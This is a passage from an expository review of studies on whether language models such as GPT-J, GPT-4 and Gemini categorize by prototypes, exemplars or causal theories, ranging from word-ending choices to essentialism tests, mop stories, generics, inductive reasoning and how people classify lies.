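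The adjective "pepulative" shows how the versions can differ. Both rule learners chose "pepulativity", because their most reliable matching rule adds -ity after -tive. The GCM that counts distinct words also chose "pepulativity". For adjectives in -lative, the Pile has 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness. But the GCM gives close neighbors the most weight, and one of them is "manipulative", for which the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. In the GCM that counts occurrences, neighbors like this outweighed the rest, so it chose "pepulativeness", as did GPT-J.

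Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy with stored examples and not by rule. The evidence from -ous is fairly good, since the GCM that counts occurrences did significantly better than all three alternatives. For -ive, it beat the rule learner that counts occurrences by about 16 choices out of 600, a difference Hofmann and colleagues do not mark as significant. Storing examples didn't help by itself, since the rule learner matched GPT-J better than the GCM did on both endings when both models counted distinct words. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about three choices in ten.

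The comparison also didn't include a prototype model. Such a model, with one summary of the adjectives that take -ity and another of those that take -ness, would probably get "pepulative" wrong, because a few close neighbors go against the general trend. But we don't know how it would have done over all the adjectives, so the result is evidence for exemplars over rules, but not over prototypes.

### The effect of single words

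GPT-J might still use a rule for regular endings and stored examples for the others, as some linguists think people do when they form past tenses. On their account, the rule produces "selfishness", so nobody needs to remember the word and its frequency shouldn't matter.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on real adjectives with ten different endings, using only adjectives for which the Pile contains either the -ity noun or the -ness noun, but not both. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log probability between the noun that occurs and the one that doesn't. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur more than 100 times than about nouns that occur at most 10 times. This held for every ending and every prompt, including regular endings like -ish and -less, but the difference was larger for endings that take both -ity and -ness. A measure of how evenly an ending is split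 between the two accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the size of the effect.

We would expect this from a system that combines its memory of a particular word with the influence of that word's neighbors. A weak memory of "selfishness" does no harm if all the neighbors take -ness, but the strength of the memory matters more when the neighbors disagree. GPT-J also seems to have stored a great deal, since it preferred the noun that is more common in the Pile for 89.5 percent of the 48,995 adjectives in this part of the study.

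The result counts against the idea that GPT-J produces regular nouns by rule without storing them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rule at all. Language models are trained to predict text, so they tend to give common words higher probabilities however they handle new ones. A model with a perfect rule for adjectives ending in -ish could still be more confident about "selfishness" than about a rare noun with the same ending.

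Rule-like behavior and frequency effects do occur together elsewhere. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, trained several copies of BERT from scratch and tested whether they made verbs agree with their subjects. The copies often did well on subject-verb pairs that never occurred in training, but word frequency strongly affected their performance. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) found that transformers learning verb forms did poorly on whichever class of verbs was rarer in training, even when that class was the regular one.

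### Occurrences and distinct words

Earlier research suggests that people extend an ending to new words more readily if they know many different words that have it, and that hearing one of those words repeatedly adds little.

Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives and compared the majority's choices with those of each model. The GCM that counts distinct words came closest, matching people on 76 percent of the -ive adjectives and 64 percent of the -ous adjectives. The GCM that counts every occurrence of a word matched 70 and 52 percent, and GPT-J matched 63 and 50 percent. GPT-4, which was asked directly which noun it preferred, matched only 44 and 40 percent. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that both language models rely too heavily on how often each word occurs, and that GPT-4 may do so more than GPT-J.

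This contrast is less secure than it looks, because the speakers hardly agreed with each other on -ive and -ous, the endings that matter. A preprint of the same study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), reports their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.90 for -ish but only 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, so there was little shared preference for a model to match on those two endings. GPT-4's results are also hard to interpret. The GCM that counts occurrences predicted 80 percent of GPT-4's choices on -ous but exactly half on -ive, which is no better than chance.

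A separate test with real words avoids the problem of disagreement. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare words that people had rated for familiarity and compared those with recognizable parts to those without. People had rated the words with recognizable parts as more familiar on average, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities, roughly in line with how often they occur. Nothing in this test suggests that GPT-J gets the same benefit from known parts, though a probability isn't quite the same as a feeling of familiarity.

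At least one transformer responds to the number of distinct cases. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, gave GPT-2 further training on an invented language in which every sentence had three words: a new word, then X or Y, then A or B. One of the middle words could follow 100 first words, and the other could follow only 10. Both the first and the middle word affected how likely A was.

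Suppose that a certain first word has appeared only once, before X, and the sentence ended in A. A sensible learner wouldn't conclude that A always follows. It would also use what happened after other words that came before X. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the standard formula is

estimate = w × (average for this case) + (1 − w) × (average for the group), where w = n / (n + r)

Here n is the number of times the case has occurred, and r is the variation within a case divided by the variation between cases. If r is 4, a case seen once gets a weight of 0.2 and the group gets 0.8. A case seen 36 times gets a weight of 0.9.

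GPT-2 behaved much like this formula. It relied more on the group when the case was rare, when the cases in the group behaved alike, and when the group contained many distinct cases, though this last effect was weaker than in an ordinary statistical model of the same data. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 treated all the first words that came before X alike. By the twentieth pass, it relied mostly on what had followed each particular word. It was most accurate after the eleventh pass, when it used both kinds of information.

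A group average works like a prototype, and the record of a particular case works like an exemplar. A model that pools in this way could appear to use prototypes for things that are rare in its training data and exemplars for things that are common there. Kapatsinski built the tiny language to suit the formula, so we can't assume that the same balance holds for concepts such as "bird" or "lie".

### From word endings to concepts

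If models weight examples by how often they occur, their category judgments could be strongly biased toward whatever people write about most. Suppose a model has read about robins 1,000 times and bats 100 times, and a new animal has a similarity of 0.1 to robins and 0.5 to bats. If each kind counts once, the GCM gives a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, that the animal belongs with bats. If each mention counts, the similarities add up to 100 for robins and 50 for bats, and the probability falls to 0.33.

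But there are good reasons to doubt that a finding about -ity and -ness carries over to category judgments. The two endings mean nearly the same thing, and no fact about the world makes "pepulativity" right or wrong, whereas it is a fact that a bat is not a bird, and many sentences in the training text state it. A choice between endings also leaves nothing for a theory to explain. A child who says that the altered skunk is still a skunk has a reason beyond resemblance, but there is rarely a comparable reason for saying "sensitivity" instead of "sensitiveness". Hofmann and colleagues also note that they studied only one process of word formation.

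The method could transfer to animal categories better than the result. Researchers could collect what a language model's training text says about animals, fit a prototype model and the GCM to it, and see which better predicts how the language model classifies invented animals. The main difficulty would be measuring similarity. Adjectives are similar if they share sounds, which a program can check, but someone has to decide which features make two animals similar, and a poor choice could make either fitted model fail.

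Another approach is to check during training whether a model learns about single words or whole classes first. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) did this with versions of GPT-2 small saved during training. They compared verbs like "give" and "sell", where "to the" usually introduces a recipient, with verbs like "go" and "walk", where it introduces a place. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs in the same class. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. A simple program that only counted which words occurred with each verb showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns the abstract class first, which counts against the exemplar account.

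Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no classes at all can produce the same order. Their learner keeps separate counts for each verb and shares nothing between verbs. It estimates the probability that a given word comes next as

(count + k) / (n + k × V)

where n is the number of words it has seen after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 here), and k sets how cautious it is. At the start, every word has a probability of 0.001. If k is 0.001, seeing a word once raises its probability to about 0.5. If k is 1, it rises only to about 0.002.

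With a low k, any two verbs look different as soon as they have been followed by different words, and differences within a class came first in about 98 percent of the simulations or more. With k at 1, differences between the classes came first in 70 percent, because of how Jian and Manning defined the two events. Differences between classes count once verbs in different classes are reliably further apart than verbs in the same class, however small the distances. In the version of the criteria that Houghton and Kapatsinski used, differences within a class count only once they pass a fixed size. A learner with a higher k keeps all its distances small for a long time, so it meets the first criterion early and the second one late.

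The order of learning is therefore poor evidence for either account. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the two accounts can be separated in a neural network. What a network learns about "give" includes everything "give" has in common with "sell", so it may have no separate knowledge of the class. This is a serious concern for attempts to locate a prototype inside a model. It matters less for studies of behavior, because a learner that compares "pepulative" with its neighbors can still give a different answer from one that applies a general rule.

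### Red airplanes and broken airplanes

The main part of LECAT, the study by Mun and colleagues, deals with ordinary categories. Its comparisons between airplanes with different details all come from a single order that the probability of "fast" should follow:

airplanes with strong engines > airplanes ≥ red airplanes > airplanes with broken engines > slow airplanes

They scored each phrase by the log probability of "fast" as the next word minus the log probability of the model's most likely next word. If "fast" has a probability of 0.02 and the most likely word has 0.10, the score is log(0.2), or −1.6. Scores closer to zero mean a stronger association. The score also falls if the most likely word's probability rises while "fast" stays at 0.02.

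The 199 category-feature pairs included facts about objects (lemons are yellow), stereotypes about nationality and gender (men are childish), and 99 pairs taken from the models' own output. Mun and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Mun and colleagues treat the comparison between airplanes and red airplanes as a test of whether knowledge transfers to new instances. A model passes if "fast" scores at least about as high after "airplanes are" as after "red airplanes are". The smallest Pythia model passed for 71.4 percent of the pairs, and two of the larger ones passed for 95.5 percent. A high pass rate doesn't establish transfer, because a model would pass even if it gave red airplanes almost no chance of being fast.

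Memorization could also explain this rise. Mun and colleagues suggest it as the reason sensitivity to helpful details falls from 81.9 percent to about chance in larger models. If a model has learned the plain statement "airplanes are fast" more firmly, that statement will score well against any longer version. This helps the model when the added detail is irrelevant but hurts it when the detail should make the feature more likely.

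Models did worst at the bottom of the order, ranking the damaging detail above the contradictory one in only 10 to 24 percent of cases. Some of these failures may reflect flaws in the test. For the claim that pigs are intelligent, the damaging details included "plastic pigs" and "toy pigs", and the contradictory phrase was "unintelligent pigs". It's hard to see why a plastic pig should be more likely to be intelligent than an unintelligent one. A contradictory word may also make a model more likely to predict its opposite, because people often write opposites such as "slow" and "fast" close together.

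### Repetition, instances and exceptions

Mun and colleagues then looked for explanations in the training text. For each pair, they sampled 4,000 excerpts and had a language model sort them into types. Some repeat the plain statement, and some describe a particular member that has the feature. Others mention an exception without explaining it, such as a hunter's remark about shooting "such a small moose". The rest connect the feature to circumstances that strengthen or weaken it, as when someone keeps ovens hot by feeding them charcoal. A person who checked 115 excerpts agreed with the model's sorting on 83 percent of them.

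Models tended to do slightly better on pairs whose excerpts often gave strengthening circumstances, and slightly worse on pairs with a lot of plain repetition. The strongest of these correlations was 0.21, which would account for about 4 percent of the variation. Only two of all the correlations calculated remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Individual pairs show the pattern more clearly, though Mun and colleagues picked them from the extremes. Models did badly on the claim that blueberries are rich in antioxidants. Of the excerpts that mention both, 67 percent simply repeat the claim, compared with a median of about 1 percent for all pairs. OLMo 3 did well on the claims that scissors and sledgehammers are dangerous, which its training text often ties to particular circumstances. The stereotype that Japanese people are hardworking was among the three worst pairs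 for both model families.

The 68-million-parameter models could show whether the type of text causes these differences, because only their stories about valins and pezzdens varied. In the repetition stories, the narrator says two or three times that valins are poor. The instance stories introduce three poor valins called Lila, Max and Sam. In an exception story, a valin called Tara "was not poor" and buys a new lamp. In the circumstance stories, a flood makes valins poor or a prize makes them rich.

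Stories about instances protected the plain statement less than repetition did. With instance stories, the statement held up against irrelevant variations in 56 percent of comparisons, compared with 90 percent with repetition. Helpful details raised the feature in 29 percent of comparisons with instance stories and 3 percent with repetition. This is a little surprising if models build a summary from the cases they read, since Lila, Max and Sam are all poor and differ in everything else. But the repetition stories had an advantage because they contained the test sentence almost word for word.

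When a model was trained only on exceptions, the plain statement held up against irrelevant variations in only 17 percent of comparisons. Mun and colleagues say that this training "largely erases the default association". Strictly, there was no default to erase, because their instructions for writing the exception stories forbade any mention of the usual rule, so a model trained only on those stories never read that valins are poor. We can't infer from this result what happens when a model that has learned a rule is then trained on a few exceptions, which is more common in real text.

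A random mixture of all the types had the best overall score, at 0.51. Stories about circumstances and a mixture that ran from easy types to hard ones both scored 0.49, followed by repetition at 0.47, instances at 0.45 and exceptions at about 0.4. The overall score is the average of four comparisons, and putting the phrases in random order would score about 0.5. The models did not order them randomly, however. Whatever they were trained on, they ranked irrelevant details above damaging ones at least 86 percent of the time and damaging details above contradictory ones at most 13 percent of the time. These two results nearly cancel out in the average, so the differences in the overall score come mostly from the other two comparisons.

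The stories the models generated give a better sense of what they had learned. The model trained on repetition and the one trained on the ordered mixture both continued "The valins are" with "poor". Given "Once upon a time, there was a valin", the repetition model generated a story about another poor valin, while the mixture model's story was about a valin called Nira, who was not poor and had "a big, shiny car".

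Generalizing far from this experiment would be risky because it covered two invented groups, with one feature each and a handful of test sentences. The models were also barely fluent, averaging less than 5 out of 10 for grammar at the end of training. Results from the open models suggest that findings from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

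## Tests of causal, functional and hidden properties

On the theory account, Keil's altered skunk is still a skunk, even if it looks like a cat. Researchers have given language models similar stories about animals and tools. They have also asked which features are characteristic of a kind and which properties carry over from one kind to another.

### Chickens, worms and purposes

In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues took stories from published experiments on people, including Keil's, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open multilingual model, 50 times each. They counted how often the models' answers matched the answer most people had given. GPT-3's answers matched 49 percent of the time on Keil's study and between 63 and 75 percent on a series of studies by David Rose and Shaun Nichols.

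In one of Rose and Nichols's stories, scientists operate on a bee until it looks like a spider. People say it is still a bee if it goes on making honey, but a spider if it spins webs. Rose and Nichols found that people rely on purpose in this way for a wide range of things, from artifacts to non-living natural things. They concluded that people treat a thing's purpose as its essence, whereas Keil and Gelman had emphasized its insides. Zhang and colleagues, including Rose, noticed that GPT-3 agreed with people mostly when the story stated a purpose or a material.

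They then wrote new stories about twelve things: four animals (chicken, cow, worm and bat), four nonliving natural things (lightning, cloud, sun and soil) and four artifacts (bed, microwave, lotion and keychain). They asked GPT-3 for the purpose of each and used its most common answer. A chicken's purpose was to produce eggs, and a worm's was to help decompose organic matter. In a typical story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. The model then had to say whether it was a chicken or a worm.

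In the first experiment, a change of purpose raised the share of answers naming the new thing by 80 percentage points, while a change of appearance raised it by 11. The second experiment replaced purpose with what the thing was made of. Material had an effect of 46 points and appearance 26. The third experiment varied purpose, material and appearance. Purpose had a larger effect than material by 74 points for artifacts and 59 for animals, but by only 7 for nonliving natural things like lightning and soil. Material had a larger effect than appearance by 14 points for both artifacts and animals, and by 43 for nonliving natural things. BLOOM showed much weaker effects, but Zhang and colleagues had to limit its output so tightly that most of its answers were unclear.

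Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 categorizes things by their essential properties. A simpler explanation is that it uses a prototype with a heavy weight on egg production, which would give the same answers without any belief about why eggs matter. This weighting is plausible because GPT-3 itself had most often given producing eggs as the purpose of a chicken. The wording may also have encouraged these answers, since "the thing looked like a chicken" often suggests in English that it wasn't one.

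The size of the effect for animals is also odd if GPT-3 picked up the essentialism that Gelman described, because an animal's insides should then matter more than what it does. Some defenders of essentialism argue that people use purpose only as a clue to the insides. This can't easily explain GPT-3's answers in the third experiment, since the stories stated purpose and material separately. But no people took part in the three new experiments, so we can't tell whether people would have favored purpose as strongly as GPT-3 did.

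### What makes something a mop

For tools, psychologists have a more detailed theory, called HIPE, which Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman tested in 2004. It proposes that people understand a tool through two causal chains that lead to the same outcome:

design history → physical structure → outcome

user's goal → action → outcome

Someone ties thick cloth to a stick to make a tool for wiping up spills. Later, someone else who wants a dry floor presses the cloth against a spill. The maker's intention affects the floor only through the object's structure, and the user's goal affects it only through the action. So the maker's intention should make little further difference to people's judgments once they know the structure, and the user's goal should make little further difference once they know the action.

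Chaigneau and his colleagues wrote a story in which Jane makes such an object and John uses it on a spill. They then wrote other versions, each with one of the four factors altered. In the version with an altered structure, the object is a bundle of plastic bags on a stick. People rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that John had wiped up the spill, how well the scenario illustrated the function of a mop, and how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. The researchers also wrote similar stories about a pencil and a whistle.

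In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave the same stories to GPT-4, GPT-3 and Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023. The table shows how much each alteration lowered the average rating.

| Altered factor | Outcome: people | Outcome: GPT-4 | Function: people | Function: GPT-4 | Name: people | Name: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
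| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 followed the human pattern closely, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Both GPT-4 and people judged that a wrong action would seriously hinder drying the floor, but treated it as a much weaker reason not to call the object a mop. The object's structure mattered most in whether it was called a mop.

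GPT-4 matched people less closely when it had to answer yes or no. The user's goal then had no effect on its answers to any of the three questions, and only structure affected its answers about the name, whereas people's ratings had dropped at least slightly for every factor. Musker and Pavlick attribute this to the answer format, because the small effects returned when GPT-4 used the seven-point scale.

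GPT-3 did worse. HIPE predicts that structure matters more than history, and action more than goal, which gives six comparisons across the three questions. GPT-3 got three of the six right on the scale and five with yes-or-no answers. Falcon-40B got all six right in both formats. In a second experiment, altering both the history and the goal should lower the ratings more than altering either alone. GPT-4 and GPT-3 passed this test, but Falcon-40B failed it, which makes its perfect score on the first experiment harder to trust.

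These results seem to conflict with the chicken and worm story, where purpose mattered most. But the mop's history refers to what its maker intended, while the altered chicken's "purpose" was what it actually did. GPT-3 may have responded to the chicken's behavior rather than to any idea of what chickens are for.

A prototype that gave most weight to the cloth and the stick could produce most of the naming results. It couldn't easily explain why a wrong action matters a lot for one question and little for another, a pattern on which GPT-4 also matched people. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 had learned how household objects such as mops work, at least for the three tested, but weaker evidence that it used this knowledge to decide what counts as a mop.

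### Characteristic features and common ones

A feature can be common in a kind without seeming to be part of what that kind is. Many cars have radios, but a car without one is no less a car. Laying eggs, by contrast, seems to be part of what ducks are, even though only females do it. A model that weighted features only by how common they are would miss this difference.

In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) asked 84 people to rate how true statements such as "Airplanes have wings" are, on a scale from −3 to 3. That statement averaged 2.9, and 2.6 when it began "Because they are airplanes". "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same addition. The added words lower the rating much more when a feature is merely usual than when it comes with being that kind of thing. People's ratings still showed this distinction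 when Hu and colleagues controlled for prevalence, meaning how common the feature is.

In six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the representation of a kind was more similar to the representations of its characteristic features than to those of merely common ones, but this difference largely disappeared after controlling for prevalence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the statements directly, as people had. After the same control, the distinction barely remained in GPT-3.5's ratings but was clear in GPT-4's.

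Hu and colleagues interpret this as progress between generations of models. It may be, but they also changed the method. They asked only the newer models for ratings, and measured the older ones by the similarity between their representations. As we saw earlier, that similarity is a poor guide to typicality even in models that write sensible answers about it. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is cleaner because both answered the same questions.

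The most recent study, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models on generics, which are sentences like "Ducks lay eggs" that describe a kind without saying how many members they cover. The models ranged from open ones with 7 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026. Each model rated how acceptable a sentence was, how common the feature was, how well the feature distinguished the kind from similar kinds, and how characteristic the feature was. The question defined a characteristic feature as one the kind is disposed to have, "whether or not every member does."

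The sentences included 84 from an earlier psychology experiment. All twelve models rated features like laying eggs as more characteristic, on average, than features that are merely common, dangerous or false of the kind. The hardest comparison was between twelve sentences like "Ducks lay eggs" and twelve like "Cars have radios", because people think the features in the first group are slightly less common. After Abassy and colleagues controlled for each model's own ratings of prevalence, seven of the twelve models still rated the first group as significantly more characteristic. The gap was 3.4 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.5 for GPT-4.1, on a scale from −3 to 3. Llama 3.1 70B rated the second group as more characteristic, though not significantly. With so few sentences, a model's result could easily miss significance by chance.

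They then asked whether this judgment helps explain which generics a model accepts. Most Canadians are right-handed, for example, but people reject "Canadians are right-handed", and so did most of the larger models. Among the 64 sentences that attribute a feature to a kind, higher ratings for characteristic features went with higher acceptability in eleven models, even after accounting for prevalence and how well the feature picks out the kind.

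In Gemini 3.8 Flash, those two statistical factors explained 10 percent of the variation in acceptability. Adding ratings of how characteristic and how striking each feature was raised this to 36 percent, and the gain came from the ratings of how characteristic it was. Striking features had no advantage in the models, whereas some psychologists think people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" because a dangerous feature needs less evidence.

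The effect was much smaller for 582 naturally occurring generics, where the same addition raised the share for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 5 to 7 percent. In almost every model, what mattered most was whether the model judged a sentence to be factually accurate. Ratings of accuracy and overgeneralization could also explain nearly everything that the psychological factors explained about the natural sentences. A model might judge "Ducks lay eggs" accurate partly because laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, but these correlations can't show which judgment depends on which.

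Abassy and colleagues also changed the hidden states of the six smallest models. They found a direction for each factor, then moved sentences with low ratings along it to the position of sentences with high ratings, and vice versa. Moving sentences up instead of down changed acceptability by up to 1.8 points for accuracy and up to 0.4 for being characteristic, on the same scale. A random direction changed it by at most 0.02. The direction for being characteristic had no effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The other five models appear to make some use of it, although three of them, OLMo 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, had shown no clear sign of distinguishing ducks from cars once prevalence was controlled.

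Several recent models separate characteristic features from common ones, which the theory account requires. But the account also says that people explain why kinds have the features they do. A model could learn from the way people write about ducks that laying eggs is characteristic of them, without learning what makes ducks lay eggs.

### Carrying a property to another kind

People also use their concepts to guess what else is true of a kind, as in Osherson's experiment with robins and penguins. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested eleven patterns that Osherson and his colleagues had described in such guesses. Misra and colleagues had tested only the effect of typicality.

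Han and colleagues wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. Each argument mentioned only "property P", so that nobody could look up the answer. They asked 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which argument in a pair was stronger. GPT-4 and people agreed on the simplest patterns:

- They extended a property more readily to similar things, such as from robins to sparrows instead of geese.
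- A typical member supported a conclusion about the whole category better than an atypical one.
- A narrow conclusion, such as one about birds, seemed safer than a broad one about animals.
- More examples from the category made a general conclusion stronger.

GPT-3.5 showed few of the eleven patterns, and its choices often seemed to depend on which argument came first.

Other patterns were weak in people too. Osherson's participants had found varied evidence more convincing. For example, they judged that evidence about hippos and hamsters supported a conclusion about mammals better than evidence about hippos and rhinos. Han's participants showed no such preference. GPT-4 preferred varied evidence for general conclusions about mammals and birds, but not for conclusions about a particular animal.

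GPT-4's clearest failure came when an extra fact should have weakened an argument. People told that flies have a property think it fairly likely that bees have it too. They become less sure if told that orangutans also have it, perhaps because the property no longer seems specific to insects. GPT-4 significantly preferred the argument with the extra fact in all three domains, while people significantly preferred the shorter argument for birds and vehicles but not for mammals. In its written explanations, GPT-4 often treated any extra example as further support.

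Han and colleagues suggest that people ask themselves why someone chose these facts. A helpful speaker who wanted to make a point about bees wouldn't bring up orangutans. That would be a kind of theory, though a theory about speakers and not about insects. But a model based on similarity can predict the same pattern. Osherson's similarity-coverage model, with the setting that Han and colleagues used, scores an argument about a particular animal as

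strength = 0.5 × (similarity of the conclusion to the closest example) + 0.5 × coverage

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of a category and the example closest to it. The category is the smallest one that includes everything the argument mentions. Suppose bees have a similarity of 0.6 to flies, and insects have an average similarity of 0.5 to flies. The argument from flies to bees then scores 0.55, the average of the two. Adding orangutans as a second example widens the category from insects to animals. If animals have an average similarity of only 0.3 to the closer example, the score falls to 0.45.

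This formula can produce all eleven patterns without any belief about causes, so GPT-4's successes and failure are weak evidence for or against the theory account. Causal knowledge should matter more for animals such as mice and owls, because an owl might catch a disease from the mice it eats even though the two animals aren't very similar. Han and colleagues point out that people use causal relationships in this kind of reasoning, but none of their eleven patterns required them.

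### Repeating what people say

Contamination is a concern here too, because psychologists published Keil's stories, the mop stories and the sentences about ducks and cars years before these models were trained. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3 doesn't rule this out, since we would expect a more capable model to be better both at recalling text from its training data and at reasoning about causes.

Direct copying doesn't explain all of the results, because Zhang and colleagues used new pairs of things and Han and colleagues generated new arguments. GPT-3 also scored only 49 percent on Keil's famous study, which is poor for a model that had memorized it, although Zhang and colleagues used a different version of GPT-3 for the published stories than for the new ones.

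A broader form of the objection is harder to answer. People often write about what things are for and what they really are, so a model could judge new cases as an essentialist would just by learning how people talk. For example, it could associate "produces eggs" with "chicken" even when the surrounding story is strange.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that if a system trained only on text gives essentialist answers, language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs, and children may get them that way. Hu and colleagues similarly take GPT-4's success as evidence that text contains enough information to learn the difference between characteristic and common features. Some psychologists had argued that nobody could learn this difference by association, because English grammar doesn't mark it. Hu and colleagues still think it rather unlikely that people learn it the same way GPT-4 does.

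This is a good reply to the objection that a belief learned from other people's sentences isn't a real belief, since most of us know about DNA only because someone told us. But it only addresses where the answers come from, and we also want to know what the model does with what it learned. A person with a theory of chickens can work out what would happen in a case that nobody has described, but someone who has learned only the usual verdicts can't, just as a person may be able to state a moral definition but not apply it.

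Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from a model's answers alone. Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to conclude from GPT-4's results that it processes these words as people do. Psychologists had generally assumed that success on the mop stories depends on experience of physical objects and goals. Musker and Pavlick suggest that if a model without such experience succeeds, the stories may not be a good test for it in people either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) more readily interprets the same results as a sign of causal models inside GPT-4. The answers fit both views, so it would help to test cases where familiar ways of talking don't suggest an answer.

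### Causes with unfamiliar names

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal reasoning experiment in which 48 students read about two independent causes of one effect. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students judged how likely one of the three was, given information about the others.

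The most revealing question is how likely a cause is, given that the effect has happened. Suppose an effect has only two possible causes, each of which is present half the time and, when present, produces the effect 80 percent of the time. If the effect has happened and the second cause is absent, the first must be present. If the second is present, the probability of the first drops to about 0.55, because the second could have produced the effect on its own. A reasoner who had merely associated the two causes and the effect with one another would instead think the first cause more likely when the second was present.

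People make the right adjustment, called explaining away, but only weakly. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus adjusted more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro adjusted in the wrong direction. The models' answers also varied more with the subject matter than people's did, so the models may have relied partly on text about cities and religion in their training data.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the test to more than 20 models and added a version that replaced the names with random strings, such as "u8jzPde0Ig". Most models explained away more strongly than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly the same way when the names were replaced and when irrelevant sentences were added to the text. Smaller and older models were less stable, though many improved when they reasoned step by step. People were not tested on the random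 strings, so we don't know how they would have answered.

The models can't have relied on familiar sentences about "u8jzPde0Ig", so this is better evidence of causal reasoning than the stories about chickens and mops. They may still have recognized a standard textbook problem. They also followed the stated causes more rigidly than people, who allowed for causes that the text hadn't mentioned. The models only had to judge which events were likely and never had to decide what kind of thing something was.

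Researchers could adapt the same materials to test categories. Bob Rehder, who worked on both studies, proposed in 2003 that people judge membership partly by whether a thing's features fit the causal links they expect. For example, in an invented species called the dorvin, three quarters of the animals have thick blood. Thick blood makes a dorvin slow 80 percent of the time, and other causes make any dorvin slow 10 percent of the time, so 64 percent of dorvins are slow. The table shows how common each combination of features should be according to someone who knows the causal link, and according to someone who knows only how common each feature is.

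| Features of the animal | Separate features only | With the causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Thick blood and slow | 0.48 | 0.615 |
| Thick blood, not slow | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Slow, normal blood | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.225 |

If other animals are equally likely to have any of the four combinations, these numbers also rank the animals by how likely they are to be dorvins. Under a simple prototype, the animal with neither feature ranks last. Someone who uses the causal link ranks it second, because normal blood and normal speed fit together. If a researcher reversed the causal link, so that slowness thickened the blood, and kept the same probabilities, the two animals with only one feature should swap ranks.

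The researcher would have to describe the causal link without showing the model any dorvins. Otherwise an exemplar model could learn the same pattern from the examples, since most of them would have both features or neither. Both the names and the causal relationships would have to be new, because a model might already connect thick blood with slowness.

A model that passed this test would have used a theory it had just read in its prompt, which wouldn't tell us whether its concept of a duck, learned in training, works the same way. To get closer, researchers could train the model on documents that describe the causal link, then ask about new dorvins without the documents in the prompt, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their nonsense animals.

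## What each account predicts for harm and deception

A language model's judgments about harm and deception matter more than whether it calls a bat a bird, especially in unfamiliar cases, where relying on a prototype, a set of exemplars or a theory would lead to different mistakes. What people mean by "harm" and "deception" is a useful starting point for predicting those mistakes.

### Lying by degrees

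Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, applied the prototype account to the word "lie". They proposed that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive someone. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these features. In one, a man who has eaten a cake denies it, so all three features are present. In another, a nurse mixes up two patients' charts and tells the doctor the wrong operation, so her statement is false, but she believes it and doesn't mean to deceive anyone. In a third, a guest who didn't enjoy himself thanks his hostess for a "terrific party" but doesn't expect her to believe him.

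American participants said whether each character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Coleman and Kay turned the answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was). The story with all three features scored by far the highest and the one with none by far the lowest. In 19 pairs, one story had all the features of the other and at least one more, and in every pair most people scored the story with more features higher. Coleman and Kay found that the speaker's belief mattered most, then the intent to deceive, then actual falsity.

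They took this as evidence against a definition of lying, but it has the same weakness as Rosch's ratings. People also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has a strict definition. The average score is also ambiguous, since a 4 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the participants were certain it was a lie and half were certain it wasn't.

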